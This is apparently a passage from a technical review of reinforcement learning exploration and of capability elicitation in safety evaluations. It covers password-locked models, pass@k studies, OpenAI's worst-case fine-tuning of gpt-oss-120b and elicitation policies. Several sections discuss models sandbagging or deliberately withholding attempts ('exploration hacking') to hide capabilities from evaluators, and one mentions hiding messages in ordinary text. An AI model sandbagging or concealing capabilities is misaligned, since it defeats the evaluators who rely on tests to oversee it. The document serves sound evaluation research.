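More recent work has repeated the password test on newer and larger models, mostly with methods other than reinforcement learning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, editing the models' internal activity recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between accuracy without the password and accuracy with it, and fine-tuning did about as well. On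 three locked models released by another team, the same editing method recovered 99, 94 and 44 per cent. It also unlocked programming in models specialised in code, but was unreliable on Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model. The method relies on a comparison with the model's honest answers, which the researchers obtained by using the password, so the results confirm that the models have the skill but do not show whether training with rewards alone would recover it.

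Training with rewards alone has had mixed results. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one deliberately underperforming model from 25 per cent, which is chance level, to over 50 per cent, but left another's flat.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Reinforcement learning had run into the same problem years earlier in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player moves through a series of rooms, avoiding enemies and collecting keys and treasure. DeepMind (2020) lists it among four games in which its Deep Q-network of 2012 and the agents that followed "consistently failed to score". That description fits the early agents but is too sweeping for the specialised methods of the later 2010s.

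Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain why the game is so hard. The player earns no points until touching the first key, which requires climbing down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing up a third ladder. As in the ten-step example, the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances of completing each part, and random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

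They solved this by changing where the agent starts. They recorded one successful game, scoring 71,500 with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of this recording, where the agent needed only a few correct actions to do as well as the human player. Once at least 20 per cent of attempts matched the recorded score for the remaining stretch, the program moved the starting point slightly further back, and it repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent learned from the game's own score using ordinary PPO, and never trained on the human player's actions.

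An agent can learn much faster if it starts near the reward and its starting point moves back as it learns. In a toy problem, an agent has to walk along a cliff with $N$ positions, and at each one it must choose between a step forward and a fall that sends it back to the start. It gets a reward only at the far end. If it starts from the beginning, it needs on the order of $2^N$ random steps to reach the end once, which is about a million for 20 positions. If it starts one position from the end, it learns the last step almost immediately, then the second-last, and so on. The total effort then grows with $N^2$, which is 400 for 20 positions. Salimans and Chen found the same pattern in simulations, where training time grew exponentially with the usual starting point and quadratically with the moving one.

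On the real game, the trained agent scored 74,500, more than the demonstration. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. Earlier methods that gave bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states had scored 3,705.5 and 6,600, and methods that imitated human play had scored 29,384 and 41,098, although the evaluations were not standardised. The skill was rather brittle, and the agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, too long to repeat the run and check how consistent the result was. The method worked much less well on some other games, such as *Pitfall*.

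An agent can also make progress without any demonstration. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a bonus for seeing something new. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each game screen into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to predict those numbers from the screens the agent had seen. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as the bonus, which shrinks as a place becomes familiar. If the bonus had instead come from errors in predicting the next screen, the agent could have got stuck watching anything random, such as static on a television, because random events never become predictable.

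With this bonus added to the game's own points, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level. This was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In a separate experiment, Burda and colleagues trained agents only on novelty, without the game's points. These agents still consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run reached 21. They also scored points, because getting into new rooms requires keys, which are worth points. Reinforcement learning agents could therefore learn the behaviour that the early agents never discovered, once something other than the game's score rewarded exploration.

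These successes show a weaker kind of capability than unlocking a model with a password does. A password-locked model can already do the task before reinforcement learning starts, and the right prompt is enough to show it. The game-playing agents began without any skill, so no instruction could have made them play well. Their later success shows only that some setting of a network's weights can play the game, and that training with better exploration can find it. Even that may not apply to the networks that failed. Salimans and Chen used a network significantly larger than usual for Atari games and found the extra size necessary to beat their long demonstration, so a smaller network might have fallen short of 74,500 points however well it explored.

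## The case that the base model's own samples set the limit

The Atari agents began with random play and learned skills they had never shown. Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning methods don't teach language models new skills in this way. A language model can write so many different answers that it earns rewards only because its earlier training made sensible ones likely. Answers far from what the base model normally writes are almost always nonsense and earn nothing. If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. A task that the base model never solves in hundreds of samples would then be out of reach for this kind of training, and a failed run on it would reflect a real limit rather than bad luck.

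### One attempt against many

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k of base models with that of the same models after reinforcement learning. If training had taught new solutions, the trained models should solve more problems than the base models at large $k$ as well as on the first attempt.

For mathematics, the researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, along with versions that another team had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. They drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem.

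The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$, or roughly 24 problems. Two other trained models, which started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024, also eventually fell behind. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

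In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run on a set of olympiad problems, the gap grew with training. After 450 steps, pass@1 on unseen problems had risen from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Earlier in training, all six algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their summary that base models "consistently" do better at large $k$ is therefore a little too strong.

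They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar overlap on school word problems. It took 29 problems that a small model got right only after training and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. Those problems are easy, though, so the result is little evidence about problems a base model never solves.

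### Guesses, settings and chance

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. To see how much guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These small samples suggest that guessing helped both models about equally. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k = 32$ because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right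 answer.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which is that as $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success above zero. For a language model that could be all of them, as Yue and colleagues concede. The paper proposes Cover@$\tau$, which counts the tasks that a model solves with a probability of at least $\tau$. Suppose one model always solves 60 per cent of tasks and never the rest, while another solves every task 2 per cent of the time. At $k = 256$ the first scores 60 per cent on pass@k and the second 99. At $\tau = 0.5$ the first still scores 60 per cent, but the second scores zero. Cover@$\tau$ is the better guide for someone who wants to use the model, but predicting whether training will find anything to reinforce requires counting rare successes.

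A solution that never appears in evaluation may still appear in training if the two use different sampling settings. Yue and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. If a solution requires a token with a 1 per cent chance and the alternative has 99 per cent, the solution can never appear under these settings. It could appear in a training rollout at temperature 1 without the cut-off.

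The limit on answer length can also change whether the curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31 per cent of the base model's answers but only 12 per cent of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but by too little to rule out chance, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically clear.

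Yang also tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and found no crossing that survived a correction for multiple tests. In the raw figures, all four shared models fell behind their base models, between $k = 25$ and $k = 74$. The test had little power to detect small losses, and Yang used different problems and a shorter length limit than Yue and colleagues. The result weakens the claim that crossing is universal, but it doesn't show that the original crossings were noise.

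### What perplexity leaves out

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text easy to predict. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell at the low end of its range for its own answers, so these were typical of what it tends to write.

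Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, the base model will almost never write that answer, yet the answer's perplexity is only 1.4 per cent higher than if that token were certain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show that a small share of token choices accounts for most of the accuracy gain from training. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model answer 120 AIME problems, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

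So the base model could write nearly all of a successful answer, which fits the view that training draws on existing abilities. But when Zhang and colleagues sharpened the base model's distribution, making its likeliest answers more frequent, its AIME results did not consistently improve at the same length limit. Reinforcement learning had taught the model which choices to make at particular points, and sharpening did not reproduce that.

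### How tight the leash is in theory

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the theoretical counterpart to these experiments in *The Invisible Leash?*. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) summarises their argument as a claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model's representational limits. In its strictest form, the argument is that an update that only multiplies the probabilities of existing answers leaves a probability of zero at zero. But Wu and colleagues note that no permitted answer starts at exactly zero, so the strict limit excludes almost nothing in practice.

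They also work out what an idealised update would do. Let $c$ be the total probability of correct answers to a prompt under the base model. Maximising reward with a penalty for drifting from that model multiplies every correct answer by $e^\beta$ and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. The new success rate is

$$c' = \frac{e^\beta c}{1 - c + e^\beta c},$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $\beta = 10$, a success rate of one in 100,000 would rise to 18 per cent. All correct answers gain by the same factor, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$.

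The formula therefore does not support the claim that training cannot reach answers too rare to appear in a few thousand samples. It assumes that each update accounts for every possible answer, whereas GRPO uses only the answers sampled in its groups. Zhou (2026) likewise argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that exact optimisation would amplify rare correct answers, so the loss of coverage must come from training on finite samples. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network all prompts share the same weights.

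### Longer training

The main counterexample is ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They claimed that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve if training goes on long enough. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and trained it further with GRPO. To keep the model exploring over a long run, they set separate upper and lower limits on each update, discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward, and periodically replaced the reference copy so that the drift penalty would not permanently hold the model near its starting point.

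Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared the trained model with its base on mathematics, science, programming and factual questions. They used 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and usually 2,048 for each of the other questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Some of these differences are luck, because a model that very rarely solves a question may succeed in one set of samples and fail in the next.

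ProRL's best results were on puzzles. In one graph-colouring task, the base model solved essentially none of the problems on the first attempt, while the trained model solved 88 per cent. The base model reached 90 per cent when given 4,096 attempts, so most of that gain was in reliability. On Boxnet, a planning puzzle, the trained model solved 49 per cent after 16,384 attempts and the base model solved 35 per cent. This is evidence that the trained model can solve more Boxnet problems at any number of attempts a developer is likely to use, though even more attempts might still close the gap.

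Yang tested ProRL and three other models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, after removing problems that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data.

| Trained model | Change from base at one attempt | Change from base at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
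| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The two smaller models show statistically clear losses. Any loss in the two larger models could be due to chance, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably narrow a model's reach. More training does not reliably reverse the narrowing when it does occur. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model's reach and prolonged training widens it. But in a different run that Wu and colleagues followed, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent over 300 steps, though that may be too few steps to count as prolonged training.

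### "Did not" and "cannot"

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark for the disputed case. They collected 181 school-level mathematics problems that at least one of their models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts but a stronger model had answered correctly. They also dealt with common checker errors, such as rejecting the right numbers when they were listed in a different order.

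ProRL's base model had failed 115 of these problems. The first version of ProRL solved 7.8 per cent of them within 1,024 attempts, the second 9.6 per cent, and DeepScaleR 5.2 per cent. Skywork-OR1, which had a different base model, reached 21 per cent. Even these gains may be partly luck, because a base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 tries has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in another 1,024.

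These are poor results for reinforcement learning, but models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning solved 59 and 66 per cent of the problems their own base models had failed. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scoring well above its base model at every $k$. Training on a stronger model's answers is called *distillation*. It leaves the size and design of the network unchanged, so the earlier failures cannot have come from a lack of capacity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore blame exploration more than any inability to learn, although their comparison involves different base models and training data.

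Yue and colleagues also limit their claim to current methods and call for better exploration. Their experiments support the claim that a particular method did not teach a particular starting model new behaviours, which is much weaker than the claim that no method can. Since then, *RL Grokking Recipe* has reported a model learning a family of tasks that it had failed in 128 attempts, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports an average gain of 9.8 points in pass@256 with a small amount of teacher guidance.

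A model may also know the parts of a solution without having combined them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately but were not taught $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught them the combination. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens more generally, because training on solvable sub-tasks makes longer chains possible. As in the ten-step example, a modest improvement in each part can make a practically impossible solution fairly common.

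The results depend on what the model has learned beforehand. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model up to 512 attempts if the starting model already had the component skills, but without them the starting model caught up by 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), having the separate skills was not enough, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement until the earlier fine-tuning included some two-part problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that earlier fine-tuning can also leave less to discover. Applying reinforcement learning directly to an early checkpoint that had not seen solutions to the training questions raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Since 32 attempts is a small budget, this may reflect greater reliability rather than an ability to solve new problems.

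A base model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. After no successes in $n$ independent attempts, Wu and colleagues give the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 1,024 attempts, that is 0.29 per cent. If the true rate were that high, a training run with 320 rollouts on the problem would have a 61 per cent chance of producing at least one success. After 8,192 failures, the limit drops to 0.037 per cent, and the same run would have an 11 per cent chance at that rate. A prediction that training will fail is therefore much more reliable after thousands of failed attempts than after a few hundred, but it still depends on the assumption that training on other problems doesn't help.

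### When the trained model has lost a skill

If training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, a trained model's failure is also weaker evidence that a problem is beyond that kind of model. Yang reports that the base model for ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Someone who tested only the trained model on the second problem might wrongly conclude that the base model couldn't solve it either.

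Such losses were uncommon, affecting 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve. On those problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer but kept giving the same wrong one. Even when Yang started the answer with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, the trained model failed most of them. Taking more samples or giving a hint would therefore often have failed to reveal a skill the model had before training.

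When allowed many attempts per problem, models trained to imitate good answers solved more problems than models trained with reinforcement learning. Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four versions of GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Wu and colleagues saw a similar difference on the Minerva benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 63 per cent of problems, the fine-tuned model 67 per cent and the model trained with reinforcement learning 55 per cent.

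The losses are at least partly avoidable. Zhou changed GRPO to skip the usual reward update on prompts that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Instead, a penalty kept the model's answers to those prompts close to the base model's. Across three training runs, this gave higher single-attempt accuracy and higher coverage at large $k$ than ordinary GRPO. Developers who did not take such precautions can still run the base model and saved checkpoints on any task the final model fails.

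## The case that thorough fine-tuning can set an upper limit on capability

Safety evaluators often have to judge whether a model is unable to do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A serious but failed attempt to train the behaviour can be useful evidence that the model can't do it. If a skilled team with good data and a large budget could not train a model to do the task, someone with less skill, data and money probably couldn't either.

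Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks this reasoning into steps. The evaluator picks a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden security flaws a model could insert into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the real harm. A mistake at any step can make that limit too low. One such mistake is a training run that fails to get the model's best performance for lack of exploration.

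### A limit on whom?

The limit can apply to what people could get the model to do or to what the model itself might do. In what Redwood Research calls *human-bounding elicitation*, a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, so the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* concerns what the model might do if something in real use brought out behaviour that it did not show in testing. Here the evaluator needs evidence that training has brought out whatever real use might bring out, which comparing staff and budgets does not provide.

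Neither kind of limit applies to what someone could get from the weights with unlimited data, time and ingenuity, because no failed training run could establish such a limit.

A limit on what human attackers could get from a model can still be correct when exploration fails. If the test team's run failed because no rollout earned a reward, attackers with the same starting model, method and budget would probably fail too. But there may be many attackers. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of finding a first success, the test team will probably see a flat reward curve, yet if 20 groups each try once, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker may also have something the team lacked, such as a few good worked examples, which were enough to unlock most of the password-locked models.

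The limit can also go out of date as training methods improve. A developer who keeps the weights on secure servers can then repeat the evaluation, but no developer can recall weights once they are published. As Redwood Research points out, no test team can match the whole machine learning research community.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show the least a model can do, but not the most, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible performance. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of a certain type. When another team gave the same model a better *scaffold* (the software and tools through which a model works on a task), it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

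That example shows how badly an evaluation without fine-tuning can underestimate a model, but not how much thorough fine-tuning would miss. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse by people, if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think current evaluations very probably fall short of that, and that publishing the weights would remove most of the evaluators' advantage. So on human misuse, their main disagreement with the case for an upper limit is about whether evaluators can meet its conditions.

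### What the training has to achieve

Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning can set a limit only if any underperformance that could affect the final test also occurs on the training tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training cannot correct it.

Training must then remove the underperformance. For this to happen, the training signal has to score a poor attempt lower than it would score the model's best attempt, and the training process has to respond to that difference by improving the model.

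A sparse reward with a reliable checker meets the first of these conditions. Exploration failure violates the second, because the update cannot reinforce a better attempt that the model never made. An evaluator with a perfect scoring rule can therefore still learn very little about the model's upper limit.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples it is given rather than from its own attempts. If those examples cover the same range of cases as the test, a failure to learn from them is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on capability than a failure to learn from rewards. But evaluators most need reinforcement learning for tasks where they can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. On those tasks, they also cannot easily supply a first successful answer if the model never produces one itself.

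According to Redwood Research, Evan Hubinger's 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* gives deliberate interference with learning as the main reason supervised fine-tuning might fail. Redwood's own post is more concerned with "boring failures". With reinforcement learning, a model might also withhold attempts on purpose, which *Exploration Hacking* investigates.

Fine-tuning is the most convincing evidence of an upper limit on capability when the suspected obstacle is a simple habit, such as refusing dangerous requests. A few examples are enough to stop a model refusing, and Redwood Research expects the same to be true of other simple habits. But this does not tell us how easily training would teach a skill that the model has never assembled from its parts. For such a skill, the evaluator has to judge whether the training was good enough to build it.

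### Ordinary reasons for a thorough attempt to fail

Good demonstrations take a long time to make. A person might spend a week preparing an example of something an AI agent does in five minutes. Spending that long improves quality but leaves the evaluator with few examples, and supervised fine-tuning may not be efficient enough to bring out a complicated skill from so few.

The demonstrations may also teach a method that does not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as the human participants do. An agent trained to copy the humans might give up a method that works well for it and do worse. Something similar could happen in games. An evolutionary algorithm once found a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert* that gave it an enormous number of points. Training a system on recordings of good human players would have tested whether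 it could play as they do, not whether it could get the points by any method. Someone assessing possible harm usually needs to know about any method that works.

Sometimes nobody knows which method to demonstrate. Redwood Research gives the example of hiding messages in ordinary text. There are many ways to do this, and a model may be much better at some than others, but people may not guess which. Reinforcement learning can search for a good method without a demonstration, but if there are too many possibilities, the good ones may never appear in a rollout, and then there is no success to reinforce.

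Even with plenty of data, training may not correct a rare failure. If a model underperforms on one task in a thousand, fixing that task barely changes the average loss. Such a failure matters when success on any one task would be dangerous. A model might also learn from weeks of experience while working on a task, without any change to its weights. Training over such long periods is difficult, so a developer might be unable to bring out this ability even though the model could use it in practice.

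Evaluators can check their methods on models whose hidden skills they already know, as in the password experiments. But Redwood Research notes that this check only shows whether training can restore performance that researchers have already observed. If nobody has seen a model's best performance, evaluators have no known score to compare the training result against.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of an open model

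In 2025, OpenAI made a serious attempt of this kind before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the retrained versions. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on further reinforcement learning, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

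First, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal datasets. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it lagged furthest behind human experts on this task.

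The training substantially improved many biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The model still fell short of the experts at correcting protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

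For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable system. The challenges came from high school and university competitions and an uncategorised set. The final test used a separate set of professional-level challenges and five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that require a longer series of steps. The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference could have been chance. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

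The researchers also tried methods that did not depend on the model finding its own successes during training. They fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a precursor to o3, and on a version of those attempts that gpt-oss had reworded in its own style, but neither helped. They then had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than 4 percentage points.

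OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Could the training have missed something?

A complete lack of rewards probably doesn't explain the biology results. Several of the training sets were multiple-choice, so a guess could sometimes earn a reward, and the scores rose during training. The remaining gap in protocol correction could come from the model's limits or from the training data.

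The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. The original model already did well on high school challenges, so training on those must have produced some successes. But Wallace and colleagues do not report how many times the model attempted each of the 264 challenges during training, or how many challenges it never solved. They also do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, although which hard problems earn a reward can vary a lot between runs.

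On the professional challenges, successes did occur, but many were rare. To estimate how many attempts the model would need to solve 75 per cent of them, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble each other. With $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent and the formula is the usual one, expressed as a percentage. With a smaller $\alpha$, each extra attempt adds less. The estimate was 367 attempts. To see how much $\alpha$ matters, suppose $p$ were 10 per cent. Independent attempts would reach 75 per cent after about 13 tries, and it would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.44 to push the number up to 367.

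This extrapolation could be far off if some challenges are much harder than the rest, but it suggests that the model could occasionally solve many challenges it usually failed. Reinforcement learning on those challenges might have made the successes more common. The researchers did not train on them because they needed an uncontaminated test, but an attacker could train on any available challenge.

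The zeros on the cyber ranges are weaker evidence of what training could achieve. The model had not trained on these networks, so its score shows how well the skills from shorter challenges carried over. If the researchers had trained on the networks directly and rewarded only complete success, they might well have got no training signal. The model sometimes succeeded when given hints, so training with help might still have worked.

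Fine-tuning gpt-oss on another model's successes failed, even though it supplied answers that gpt-oss might not have found itself. This is some evidence that exploration was not the main problem. But those answers came from the high school and uncategorised challenges, and may not have contained the skills needed for harder ones. The failures Wallace and colleagues observed were mostly general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. They had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and were not surprised that a relatively small set of cybersecurity tasks made little difference.

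The researchers note that a determined attacker might add more varied data, better scaffolds, and further training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out, among other things. Their training set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The study is therefore good evidence about what a well-funded team could achieve with the data and methods of August 2025, but much weaker evidence about what later attackers could get from the same weights.

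### What companies and regulators require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. The code also requires that evaluators have adequate computing power, including enough to repeat runs, and gives 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying legal rules are binding, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

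Companies' own policies vary more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found provisions on elicitation in seven of twelve published policies. Five of them are below.

| Company | What its policy requires or describes |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning for the capability, or prompts and scaffolds that enhance it, with resources matched to those of likely attackers |
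| G42 | Prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, to avoid underestimating the model |
| Meta | Tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds and other additions that developers are likely to combine with the model |
| Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer limits of dangerous capabilities |

Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR also quotes, required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. The rules for risk reports in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are less prescriptive. They require the company to put "significant effort" into investigating possible risks, for example through capability evaluations, but do not specify fine-tuning.

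None of the elicitation provisions that METR quotes, including the European ones, requires a minimum number of attempts or a check on whether a failed training run ever produced a success. A company could therefore follow most of them and still mistake exploration failure for a limit on the model. Published test results may not rule out this mistake either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight companies report with the European requirements, lists pass@5 results as an example of extra computing effort. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all five about 95 per cent of the time.

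Guidance from evaluators has a similar aim. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, using methods such as careful prompting and access to tools. In November, METR (2025) published a template for company safety frameworks that combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins, in case the evaluation missed something.

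Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, evaluations should approximate what the expected attacker could get the model to do, including by fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. But OpenAI treats the result of any one elicitation effort as a lower bound on what the model can do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that the whole point of these evaluations is to find an upper bound.

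A safety margin can partly reconcile the two positions. The developer treats the measured score as the least the model can do and adds an allowance for what better elicitation might achieve. The allowance is hard to choose because the extra methods in the gpt-oss study added at most 4 points, while the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo added 66.

Besides safety margins, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that it had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied this standard to Astra, a model then in development. Based on expert assessments and significant advances in Astra's programming and cybersecurity results, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical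 cyber capabilities. Under this standard, a failed attempt to train a dangerous skill into a model is reassuring only if the attempt was thorough enough to show that the model is unlikely to have the skill.

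## Whether loss of randomness causes the failure

In some disappointing runs, the model does earn rewards and its score climbs for a while, but then the score levels off. By then, the model's rollouts on any one prompt are nearly identical. Researchers call this fall in policy entropy *entropy collapse*, and many blame it for the plateau. If they are right, a plateau is weak evidence about what the model could learn, because a change to the training method might restart progress. But entropy could also fall because the model has learned what it can from the data, in which case preserving entropy would not help.

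### How success removes alternatives

Verma logged a run of this kind with an agent that answered questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Over 250 steps, the agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070, its rollouts became more alike, and learning stalled. The run did not crash, but further training would only have reinforced the same narrow habits.

The collapse is self-reinforcing. Each reward makes the choices in a successful rollout more likely and the alternatives less likely. The next batch then contains more of those choices, so they are rewarded more often. As the rollouts become more alike, so do their scores, and a GRPO group with equal scores produces no update. A strategy that has become rare by then may never be sampled again.

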